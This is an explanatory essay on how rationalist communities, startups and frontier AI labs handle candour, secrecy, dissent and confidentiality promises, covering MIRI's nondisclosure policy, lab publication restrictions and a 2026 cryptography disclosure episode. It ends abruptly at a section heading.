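# Candour, secrecy and dissent in rationalist communities, startups and AI labs

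## Three settings and their rules about speech

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have rules, many of them unwritten, about what staff may tell one another, what they may tell outsiders, and what happens to people who say too much. These rules have consequences well beyond the staff, since employees are often the first to see that a model is dangerous or that the company isn't keeping a safety promise. The labs took their people and habits from the rationalist community, technology startups and large corporations, which handle speech differently. The rationalist community is a network around the online forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning through explicit argument and overlaps with AI safety work.

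Candour means saying what one believes, even when it is unwelcome, to the people entitled to hear it. An organisation can have a lot of inward candour, towards colleagues, managers and the board, and little outward candour, towards customers, regulators and the public, or the reverse. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as wanting to be "entirely unfiltered" with his staff, then 2,500 people, while accepting that "defensive communication" is often necessary in public. Dissent is stated disagreement with a decision or policy of one's own organisation or community.

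Confidentiality is the duty to keep information within an agreed circle. It may rest on a promise between two people, professional custom or a contract. A contract term that forbids someone to reveal specified information is a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding criticism of the other party, even if the criticism is true and draws only on public facts. For example, a former employee bound only by an NDA may call her old company's safety policy weak as long as she reveals nothing the agreement covers, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid the same remark.

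The law places some limits on both kinds of contract. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets set conditions, usually about its subject and recipient, and the law shields the person who makes it from retaliation such as dismissal or loss of pay. Someone who cannot tell whether her report would qualify may well say nothing. This is one form of the chilling effect, in which people keep silent about things they could lawfully say because they are afraid or cannot tell what is allowed. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not say.

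### Voice, exit and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for dissent comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a club or a government gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is whatever keeps people inside and complaining when they could leave. He was writing partly against his own profession. Milton Friedman had argued for school vouchers because parents could then express their views by moving a child to another school. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

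Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman thought that departures release pressure that would otherwise lead to complaints, and the people who leave first may also be the ones who would have complained best. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the officials who run the public ones lose those critics and may be glad of it. He suspected that some leaders want this. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he wrote that the heads of a "lazy monopoly" who face people with uncomfortable things to say "may actually have an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for them. A generous severance package for a persistent critic would be one such opportunity.

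Being able to leave easily can also make protest more effective. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder explained how in a 2017 game-theoretic model. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. Protest always has some downside, so a citizen who would lose nothing by leaving does so. Otherwise, protest works only if the government needs the citizen to stay more than it minds giving way, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than the disputed benefit is worth. When both conditions hold, the citizen may not have to protest at all. The researchers give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic cabinets kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad.

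The model leaves out how a group of people comes to act together. Difficulty in leaving can help with this, because people with no way out have more reason to organise. Hirschman thought of voice as an art that declines when leaving is too easy. He worried most about the middle ground, where exit is easy enough that critics leave, but their leaving is too weak a signal to force a change. In an AI lab, a celebrated researcher is in something like the Wallenbergs' position, but a mid-level employee with a work visa and unvested shares has to hope that colleagues will object alongside her. For that to happen, they need to know the same facts and have somewhere to discuss them.

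Brian Barry made another objection in 1974 that bears on the labs. He argued that exit and voice are separate decisions, not alternatives, so some people leave and speak out while others stay and keep quiet.

### The defaults

The table sets out the usual starting points. Particular organisations depart from them, sometimes a long way.

| | Rationalist community | Startup | Large corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
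| What colleagues may hear | Nearly everything, including blunt criticism | Nearly everything, while the firm is small | What the job requires, though some firms choose to share more |
| What outsiders may hear | Much of it, in public posts; silence needs an explicit agreement | Little: plans, finances and methods stay inside | Official statements, through people with authority to speak |
| Who decides | Each speaker; on a forum, moderators and voters | The founders, often case by case | Managers, lawyers and the communications department |
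| How a breach is punished | Lost reputation, downvotes, warnings, bans | Lost trust, then dismissal | Formal discipline, dismissal, lawsuits |

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, in 2009 for readers of his essays on reasoning. In the guide for new users, its lead moderator explains that conversation there aims to find out what is true, not to win, and that members applaud people for saying "oops". Users vote on a comment in two ways, on whether they want to see more like it and on whether they agree with it, so an unpopular argument can still rank highly. The moderators review every newcomer's first post and display rejected ones on a public page, without the username, so that others can check their decisions. Penalties range from warnings and limits on how often someone may post to temporary and full bans. They fall mainly on people who argue badly or game the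 votes, whereas an employer is more likely to punish someone for revealing too much.

The moderators have been reluctant to write this culture down as official rules. In *Should LW have an official list of norms?*, one of them calls declaring such a list "fraught" and instead offers a single norm, that one should aim towards truth with each motion. Ordinary users do much of the enforcing. A participant in the thread *What is “implicit enforcement of norms”?* distinguishes hard enforcement, which physically stops a breach, as a ban does, from soft enforcement, which makes a breach unpleasant, as downvotes more or less do.

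Organisations around the forum can have an even stronger default of openness. Lightcone Infrastructure, the small team that runs the site, has published its internal guidelines as *Two can keep a secret if one is dead*. Staff are meant to avoid direct messages, write in open Slack channels and copy their outside emails to the whole team. When an outsider asks them to treat something sensitively, they are meant to push back unless they see a good reason for it. *Can you keep this confidential?*, another essay from the same circle, points out that people mean different things by a secret, and its writer asks others not to assume he will keep something confidential unless he has specifically agreed to.

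The community is not uniformly open, however. Many of its members believe in information hazards, true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it, and that belief can lead to very strict secrecy. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, from an AI safety startup close to the community, sets a "need to know" rule for any insight that might speed up the development of powerful AI. Staff classify projects as secret, private or public, and a written list names everyone who knows each secret. The chief executive has access to every secret. Anyone who leaks intentionally, including a senior leader, is dismissed immediately. Between organisations, where dismissal is not an option, the policy relies on the threat of a permanently tarnished reputation, which Conjecture thought sufficient because the field was small.

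Startups are open internally for a more mundane reason. Pike (2026) observes in *The Rise of Transparency* that when four people share a room, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, and all the documents and channels are open anyway. Founders often then turn this side effect of small size into a principle. This openness mostly doesn't extend to outsiders. Pike's company makes a meeting tool that shares its notes with all attendees by default, and many customers asked for it to show less to external guests and more to their own colleagues.

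Openness tends to become harder to maintain as a company grows, because of distractions, leaks and legal risk. Pike lists Netflix, Stripe and Shopify among the large firms that try to stay as transparent as they can, and Apple, Palantir and Oracle among those that have moved towards sharing information on a need-to-know basis. Restriction gives a company more control, especially over surprise product launches, but it wastes some work and slows the spread of important changes through the layers of management. Apple, for one, has accepted these drawbacks without obvious damage to its business. Pike thinks most companies drift towards a "boring middle ground". This is one software founder's view of the industry, and the corporate column in the table is based as much on common business practice as on anything he documents.

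### How the labs came to mix all three

Frontier labs have quickly gone from research groups to startups to something close to large corporations, and they still employ people from each period. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and in 2019 created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021, an example of exit in Hirschman's sense. DeepMind began as a London startup in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) traces the labs' unusual internal politics to their beginnings, when many were idealistic research groups with a scientific culture of openness and collaboration.

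The rationalist influence came partly through the same people. Those who commented on Conjecture's draft secrecy policy included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic. The arguments about what to publish and what to hold back took place in one small network that spanned several companies.

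*Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former startup founder who worked there from May 2024 to mid-2025, describes layers in the company's culture. He likens the early company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In his account, OpenAI began as a group of scientists and tinkerers, happened to release a hugely popular consumer app, and later wanted to sell to governments and businesses. During his year there, the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000, which put him among the longest-serving 30%. He thought the people who had been there longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good.

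His account describes startup and corporate rules operating side by side. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him none existed. Researchers picked their own problems, small groups built prototypes without asking permission, and executives regularly joined in on Slack. Yet he found it a "very secretive place". He could tell no one outside in detail what he was working on, Slack had several workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue figures even more closely. He attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny: he regularly read company news in the press before it was announced to staff, and strangers ran bots to spot new features before launch. He left on good terms, had worked mainly on products, and calls his view a "little window", so his account is weak evidence about how the company treated people who objected to its direction.

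Anthropic has kept more of a startup's open internal discussion than its size would suggest. Every employee has a personal Slack channel, called a notebook, that colleagues can read, and the head of growth encourages staff to "argue with Dario", according to a Business Insider report that Digital Today relayed. Government customers limit this openness, because classified work brings secrecy rules that the state sets and no manager can relax.

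### What scarce researchers can demand

The labs tolerate more open dissent than most firms of their size, in good part because the best machine-learning researchers are in extremely short supply. Curi reports that competition for them drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Their terms often include favourable vesting schedules, which set when shares become an employee's own, and loose rules about posting on X, where they praise their own work, mock rivals and comment on the race between companies. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues similarly in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared of their staff deciding they work for the bad guys, because the companies would then struggle to hire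 and retain talent. Wiblin is urging more people to apply this pressure, so he has some stake in its working.

These are close to the conditions in the 2017 model. The lab badly needs the researcher, and the researcher loses little by leaving. Favourable vesting reduces that loss further, since there is less unvested stock to forfeit.

The researchers probably had some influence on OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. They have an interest in believing that they made a difference. A company spokesperson welcomed the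 internal debate but said that OpenAI's policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology and how fast that is advancing. Other sources pointed to political backlash and safety incidents, which would have pushed executives the same way even without pressure from the staff.

The bargaining power is also uneven and has limits. Curi describes a "small cadre", and most lab employees are not in it. In the week her article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Employees can make up some of the difference by acting together. More than 1,000 people signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which drew on staff at several labs. A departure can also help if others amplify it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his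 concerns. Contrary to the hydraulic picture, his exit added to the voice of those who remained, because he made his criticism public.

### Secrecy and shared facts

Much of the conflict over speech in the labs comes from one trade-off. Secrecy protects real interests, including competitive ones, such as an unreleased product or a method that makes training cheaper, and security, such as keeping back information that would help someone build a dangerous system. It also protects personal privacy. Pike has heard of employees stumbling on pay data, left visible by accident, while using AI search tools. Conjecture illustrates the risk of wide sharing with a simple calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, and nobody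 knows the true figures, but sharing a secret more widely does make a leak more likely.

Someone who wants to object to a decision has to know that it was made and why, and colleagues can support her only if they know this too. Lightcone's first argument for sharing nearly everything is that others can then point out mistakes. Conjecture accepts much of this and lists oversight among the reasons to share information, but under its policy, ideally nobody without a need to know should learn how many secret projects exist, let alone what they are about. An employee outside a project therefore cannot argue that it is a bad idea. The policy includes a partial remedy called meta-honesty. Staff do not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks them directly, they should admit that they are keeping certain things secret under a policy and explain why. A colleague who asks the right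 question can then at least challenge the reasons for the secrecy, and the policy lets anyone propose changing a project's status.

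## Deciding what to keep secret

An employee can challenge a secret only if someone decided that it should be one and gave a reason. Often nobody does. A project lead marks a document as internal because the previous one was, and the label outlives everyone who could have explained it. A deliberate decision goes through these steps:

1. Name the information exactly. A new model's design, its release date and its failures in safety tests may need different treatment.
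2. Name the people whom release would harm, and the people whom concealment would harm.
3. Choose the narrowest audience that can still use the information and check it.
4. Set a date or an event at which someone will look at the decision again.
5. Record who decided, and on what grounds.

People deciding whether to keep something secret tend to forget those whom the secrecy harms, since they rarely take part in the decision. Setting a date to review the secret matters for a similar reason, because insiders have little to gain by reopening the question and outsiders don't know to ask.

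A record of who decided to keep something secret, and why, tells objectors whom to address, and without one they can only guess at motives. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, but the report was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter, who told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to diversity topics was behind the decision. NIST declined to comment. Publishing the attacks would have carried some risk, which redaction could have reduced, but these people did not give that as the reason.

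### Five kinds of secret

The steps give different answers for different material.

| | Whom release harms | Whom concealment harms | Usual audience | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as a model's architecture | The company and its investors | Outsiders trying to check its claims | The teams that use the information | When rivals publish the same idea |
| Security details, such as an unrepaired flaw | Users of the flawed system | The same users, if attackers already know | People who can repair it | At the repair, or at a fixed deadline |
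| Information hazards, such as a recipe for a pathogen | The public | People building defences | A few vetted specialists | When defences exist |
| Personal data, such as pay or health | The person concerned | Sometimes that person, or a colleague with a grievance | That person and whoever handles the case | When the purpose ends |
| Live negotiations | The party that reveals its position | Staff and others who must live with the deal | Negotiators and those who approve the deal | Before signature |

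Labs guard their architectures, the designs of their neural networks, especially closely. To steal a trained model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, a thief has to copy a very large file, but an engineer can explain an architectural idea in a conversation and will still know it after changing jobs. The law gives labs another reason to restrict access. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it isn't generally known and the owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so a firm that let everyone read its designs could lose its legal claim to them.

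Security researchers have the most settled practice on review dates. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline stops the maker from relying on secrecy instead of fixing the flaw. Negotiations seem to have a natural end date, the signing, but a review after that is too late for anyone who objects to the deal.

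The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted information hazards into types in a 2011 paper. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough for a competent person to start working on something dangerous. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts is dangerous, and clumsy attempts at suppression can do this too. Bostrom's list is broad enough to include spoiled surprises, embarrassment and the loss of a firm's intellectual property to a competitor. A lab that calls something an information hazard therefore still has to say whom the release would hurt, since it may be the lab's own shareholders.

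### MIRI: secret unless someone decides otherwise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the theory of alignment, announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety.

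The main argument was that it is hard to predict what a basic idea will lead to. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but cannot make them faster, so alignment research like this should spread as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning that does. Alignment research like this might help people build powerful AI sooner. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it was producing, so it chose caution and possibly very long delays. Soares granted that this risk mattered less if powerful AI was close, since new ideas would have little time to spread, but his colleagues disagreed about how close it was.

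Soares also had reasons to do with the researchers themselves. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from having better ones, and staff who knew that an insight might be dangerous tended to avoid thinking it through. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely in closed rooms and at retreats, where they knew that nothing would be released without a slow and irritating process. Secrecy towards outsiders was meant to make researchers more candid with each other, since they could share ideas with colleagues first and consider the risks before telling the world. The evidence consists of self-reports, including Soares's own, from people who already took the danger seriously. He said he was describing his thinking, not arguing that everyone should do the same.

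Not all staff found the secrecy freeing. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher, who had left before the 2018 announcement, published an account of it on LessWrong. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that someone had a secret project. The critic thought this protected almost nothing, because knowing who has a secret project reveals little about its contents, and a spy would learn more from published papers. Letting people say that they had a secret project, without saying which, would have protected the ideas just as well, and is close to Conjecture's rule that staff admit to keeping secrets when asked. Because MIRI's rule was so burdensome and achieved so little, the critic suspected that it served another purpose, such as isolating people to make them easier to control.

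Another participant in the discussion, who claimed much less knowledge of daily life at MIRI, had the impression that many researchers liked the arrangement because it was simple. In this participant's view, they could have said more without breaking any norm, but found it easier to be quiet in general than to track exactly what was allowed. The critic replied that the policy was mandatory. Both accounts can be accurate, though the participant's is only an impression. It describes a chilling effect that people may welcome because staying quiet saves them effort, even though their colleagues never hear the permitted remarks.

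In late 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of the research to say why it had failed, or to avoid the same mistakes. MIRI later turned towards policy and public outreach, which depend on the kind of explaining it had set aside in 2018. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff it had recruited for technical work could make the change.

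### OpenAI: from open to selective

OpenAI's founders promised in December 2015 to strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code. Within weeks, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk replied "Yup". The public learned of this exchange only in March 2024, when OpenAI released the emails in response to a lawsuit from Musk, so researchers who had joined for the openness could not have known that the founders saw it as temporary.

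OpenAI was more candid in its 2018 charter. It said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In February 2019 it had to decide how much to publish of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper and a small version and withheld the largest. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was fairly close to the procedure above, since OpenAI named the harm, defined what it was withholding and reviewed the decision regularly. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, but they could not check this by testing the largest model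 while it stayed private.

By 2023, competition and safety had merged as reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited both and gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware or training method. Giving both reasons together makes the decision hard to review, because a competitive reason expires when rivals catch up but a safety reason may not, and readers cannot tell which one still justifies the secrecy.

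Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, thought the restrictions had reached work that the charter had promised to share. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He was by then a public critic of the company, and he gave no example of a blocked paper in the interview. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial. In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar complaint from a different part of the company, where an economist had resigned after telling colleagues that his team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

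### Google DeepMind: review before publication

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published research, which helped it hire academics. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had tightened its vetting. Generative AI papers it considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several staff members before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer paper, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the architecture behind nearly all current language models, including OpenAI's. A former employee said that being unable to publish was a career killer for a researcher. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

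A six-month embargo has one advantage over MIRI's rule, because it ends. The competitive reason for it is also easy to understand, since rivals had profited enormously from the transformer. But researchers also told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Concealing such work harms customers and regulators, while releasing it would only embarrass the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is withholding research for that reason or to protect a legitimate trade secret.

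### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The procedure is harder to apply when release could hurt almost everyone who uses the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

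The first step is to identify each piece of information. Here, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and that people should move to the post-quantum standards faster. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. This split works because people can follow the advice without the withheld details. A bank, for example, can start replacing its old encryption without knowing which part is weak.

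Publishing a method for attacking encryption would harm everyone who still relies on the affected systems, but concealing it leaves administrators unable to tell what to replace first and independent cryptographers unable to check the work. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him. Gongora recounts in *Digital security* that Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption, was affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. Prince may simply have been advising caution, but a reader without a briefing could not reconcile the two statements.

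Even the partial disclosure carried an idea hazard, since attackers could learn from it that there was something to find. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and observers could draw conclusions, right or wrong, from that.

The companies told the US government first and restricted access to the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency also learned enough for its technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, to confirm that the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report. Anthropic had just learned how hard it is to keep findings within a small group, after sharing a separate and much less dangerous result. On 16 November it had sent several outside cryptographers draft papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind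 two of the post-quantum standards. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled fingerprint of one paper's title on 29 November, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. Anthropic published that evening. A group of more than 20 cryptographers found no practical danger to current standards.

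The joint statement gives no date or event for releasing the December methods. An obvious choice would be when both companies finish moving their own systems to the new standards, which they plan to do in the first half of 2027, but they did not tie disclosure to that, and the rest of the internet will take longer. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but it is unclear who decided. Because they also withheld the discovery dates, nobody outside can check their assurance that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

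### Whether to slow the research itself

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted more than careful disclosure. According to Head Topics, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this kind of research and confine it to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. An Axios story, relayed in the Turkish report *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, added Google to the list. It reported that the companies had told the government their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and that nobody knew which of them had complied. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

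Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued against a pause the day before OpenAI and Anthropic's statement. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped to found modern cryptography, welcomed closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers. She considered responsible disclosure essential where people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but she distinguished caution about announcing results from slowing the search for them. People trust codes that have survived determined attacks, most of them in open research. Mathematical research is also not confined to one country or a handful of labs, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her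 argument in their statement, also have an interest in continuing.

The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the labs are. If rivals would find the same flaws within months, a pause mostly deprives defenders of warning time. If the labs' unreleased models are well ahead of everyone else's, each new discovery creates a secret that someone can steal, and waiting until more systems have switched over looks more attractive. Outsiders can't estimate the lead without the discovery dates and methods that the companies are withholding. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that stays secret can be useful to it. That is a reason to involve someone else in deciding when secrecy ends.

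### What secrecy costs

The lattice and December episodes drew opposite complaints. Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who called the lattice secrecy shameful and blamed it for "unnecessary panic", since the result turned out to be harmless for now. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the breathless commentary and wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes that independent reviewers issue short, dated statements of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. Such statements would not have stopped the rumours, but would have given people something to check them against.

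Publishing a result also lets outsiders correct their mistakes quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and reported that no production system was affected. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, the developers might have gone on defending a broken design.

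Outsiders can check some claimed attacks more easily than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when an attack recovers keys in a few hours, as the one on a weakened HAWK did, a lab can release the code and let anyone run it. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what its discoverers think it means. For the December findings, the public has neither code nor a theorem and must trust the companies and the officials they briefed. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers asked labs to share more than their successes, including what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt took. A lab could publish much of that without helping anyone carry out an attack.

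Secrecy also affects the people who hold the secrets. In 1968, Henry Kissinger was about to enter the White House and receive clearances above top secret. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, warned him that it would become very hard to learn from anyone without those clearances. Listening to an expert, he would keep wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people find this so tiring that they stop listening and begin to manage outsiders, caring only about what impression to leave them with. He said he had watched this happen to superiors, to colleagues and to himself.

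His evidence is his personal experience in government, where clearances were far stricter than a lab's. In a forum discussion of whether the same thing was happening at OpenAI, a former employee thought it might set in as secrecy increased. The cryptography episode shows how it could start. Some critics of the lattice secrecy wrongly took the harmless result to mean that there was nothing to worry about, when the labs had also found the weaknesses they announced in December. An insider who knew this at the time had good reason to discount those critics, and will find it easier to discount later ones, who may be right.

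## Making and refusing promises of confidentiality

Companies can back up confidentiality with contracts and the threat of dismissal. Friends, and many of the small organisations around LessWrong, have little more than one another's word to rely on, so members of the community have written a good deal about when to promise confidentiality and when to refuse.

### Asking before telling

The basic rule is to ask whether someone will keep a secret before telling them, because afterwards they can't choose not to know it. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, complains in *Can you keep this confidential?* that people often announce that something is confidential and then share it without waiting for an answer, or ask in a tone that makes it seem rude to refuse.

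Raemon suggests asking whether the other person can keep a secret, how they know, and what they mean by "secret". Few people can say how they know, because hardly anyone keeps count of the secrets they have kept or leaked. Raemon knew he had leaked at least one important secret in recent years, but had no idea how many he had kept. He thinks an organisation that promises confidentiality without checking how well its staff keep secrets builds up "integrity debt", which it will eventually have to deal with.

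If the listener is willing to keep the secret, the two agree on whether this is a promise or only a good-faith effort, whether the listener may admit that a secret exists, and whether the listener may tell one trusted adviser. They also agree on when the duty ends, for example when a product launches or a quarrel dies down. Raemon dislikes keeping secrets mostly because they pile up, so an end date makes him readier to agree. A larger organisation can decide much of this once for everyone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and sometimes receives unreleased ones from their developers, sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

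Refusing to promise secrecy is often the honest answer, because keeping a secret can be much harder than it first seems. Suppose a woman tells a friend that her partner is abusing her and asks the friend to keep it secret. Another friend then notices something odd about the partner and wants to talk about it. The friend who promised can refuse to discuss it, which gives a hint, or break the promise, or pretend to know nothing. Raemon makes few promises of secrecy and is more willing to offer a good-faith effort, making clear that it is only that. One reader warned that someone who has just let something slip, and feels exposed, may hear "I'll try, but I can't promise" as indifference.

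### Answering "I can't say"

If people answer a direct question with "I can't say" only when they have something to hide, the answer reveals that they have a secret. They can avoid this by giving the same answer every time, whether or not they have one. Rationalists call this Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist requested records about it, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that any existed.

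Refusing to answer reveals less when it is done consistently. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a researcher has a secret project. If she always answers "I can't say" when she has one, but only one time in 20 when she doesn't, hearing that answer should raise their estimate to about 69%. If she gives it every time, the estimate stays at 10%. But she must then also give it when she has no secret project and would like to deny a false rumour.

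Yudkowsky explains in *Meta-Honesty* (2018) why a policy of refusing to answer, whatever the truth is, works only for narrow classes of question, such as whether a particular submarine carries nuclear weapons. He would have to refuse to tell friends what he did last night even after ordinary evenings, in case he someday spends one hiding a fugitive. Police officers who had never heard of his policy would also find a refusal suspicious.

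It is easier to keep quiet about a whole category of information if people know the category exists. *The onion test for integrity* proposes that each layer of a person or institution may hide the layer beneath, but should not mislead others about it. Friends who have been told "I generally keep my health information private" won't take silence as a sign of good health. A lab could do the same by listing the kinds of incident it never discusses.

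### Meta-honesty and Crocker's rules

Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so he could not honestly promise never to lie. Under his alternative, meta-honesty, people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, if asked, should truthfully describe when they would lie. Suppose he tells a friend who knows his code that he spent last night at home. The friend can rule out a secret date, because Yudkowsky would have said that he couldn't discuss it, but can't rule out that he was hiding a marijuana seller from federal agents, because he has said that he would lie about that.

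The code forbids using such questions to fish for facts. If a bank has just been robbed and someone therefore asks "Would you lie about having robbed a bank?", they should get an evasive answer. Yudkowsky also requires people to be willing to defend in public every exception they allow themselves. He worried that they would forget this and think they could lie as long as they admit it when asked. Since few people ever ask, that version would excuse nearly anything. Conjecture has a narrower rule of the same name, about admitting to secrets.

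Crocker's rules deal with the listener's feelings, which are another reason people keep quiet. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Crocker's Rules*, described them as a declaration that anyone may say anything to him and that any offence he takes is his own fault. They bind only the person who declares them and don't permit anyone to be rude to others. Kuhn, in *I declare Crocker's Rules today*, put a form on his website for a few days and invited readers to tell him whether he wore too much cologne or had an entirely flawed worldview. He made it anonymous because people don't believe the promise not to be angry.

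The evidence that such declarations help is thin. A forum member who was considering one complained in *Crocker's Rules* that the standard descriptions report no results, good or bad, and wondered whether people who put up with insults lose status. A rule favouring short, blunt messages also does little to draw out useful feedback that begins as vague unease. Nor can the rules help someone whose criticism concerns a third party, since only the third party could waive the right to be offended.

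### A request that came too late

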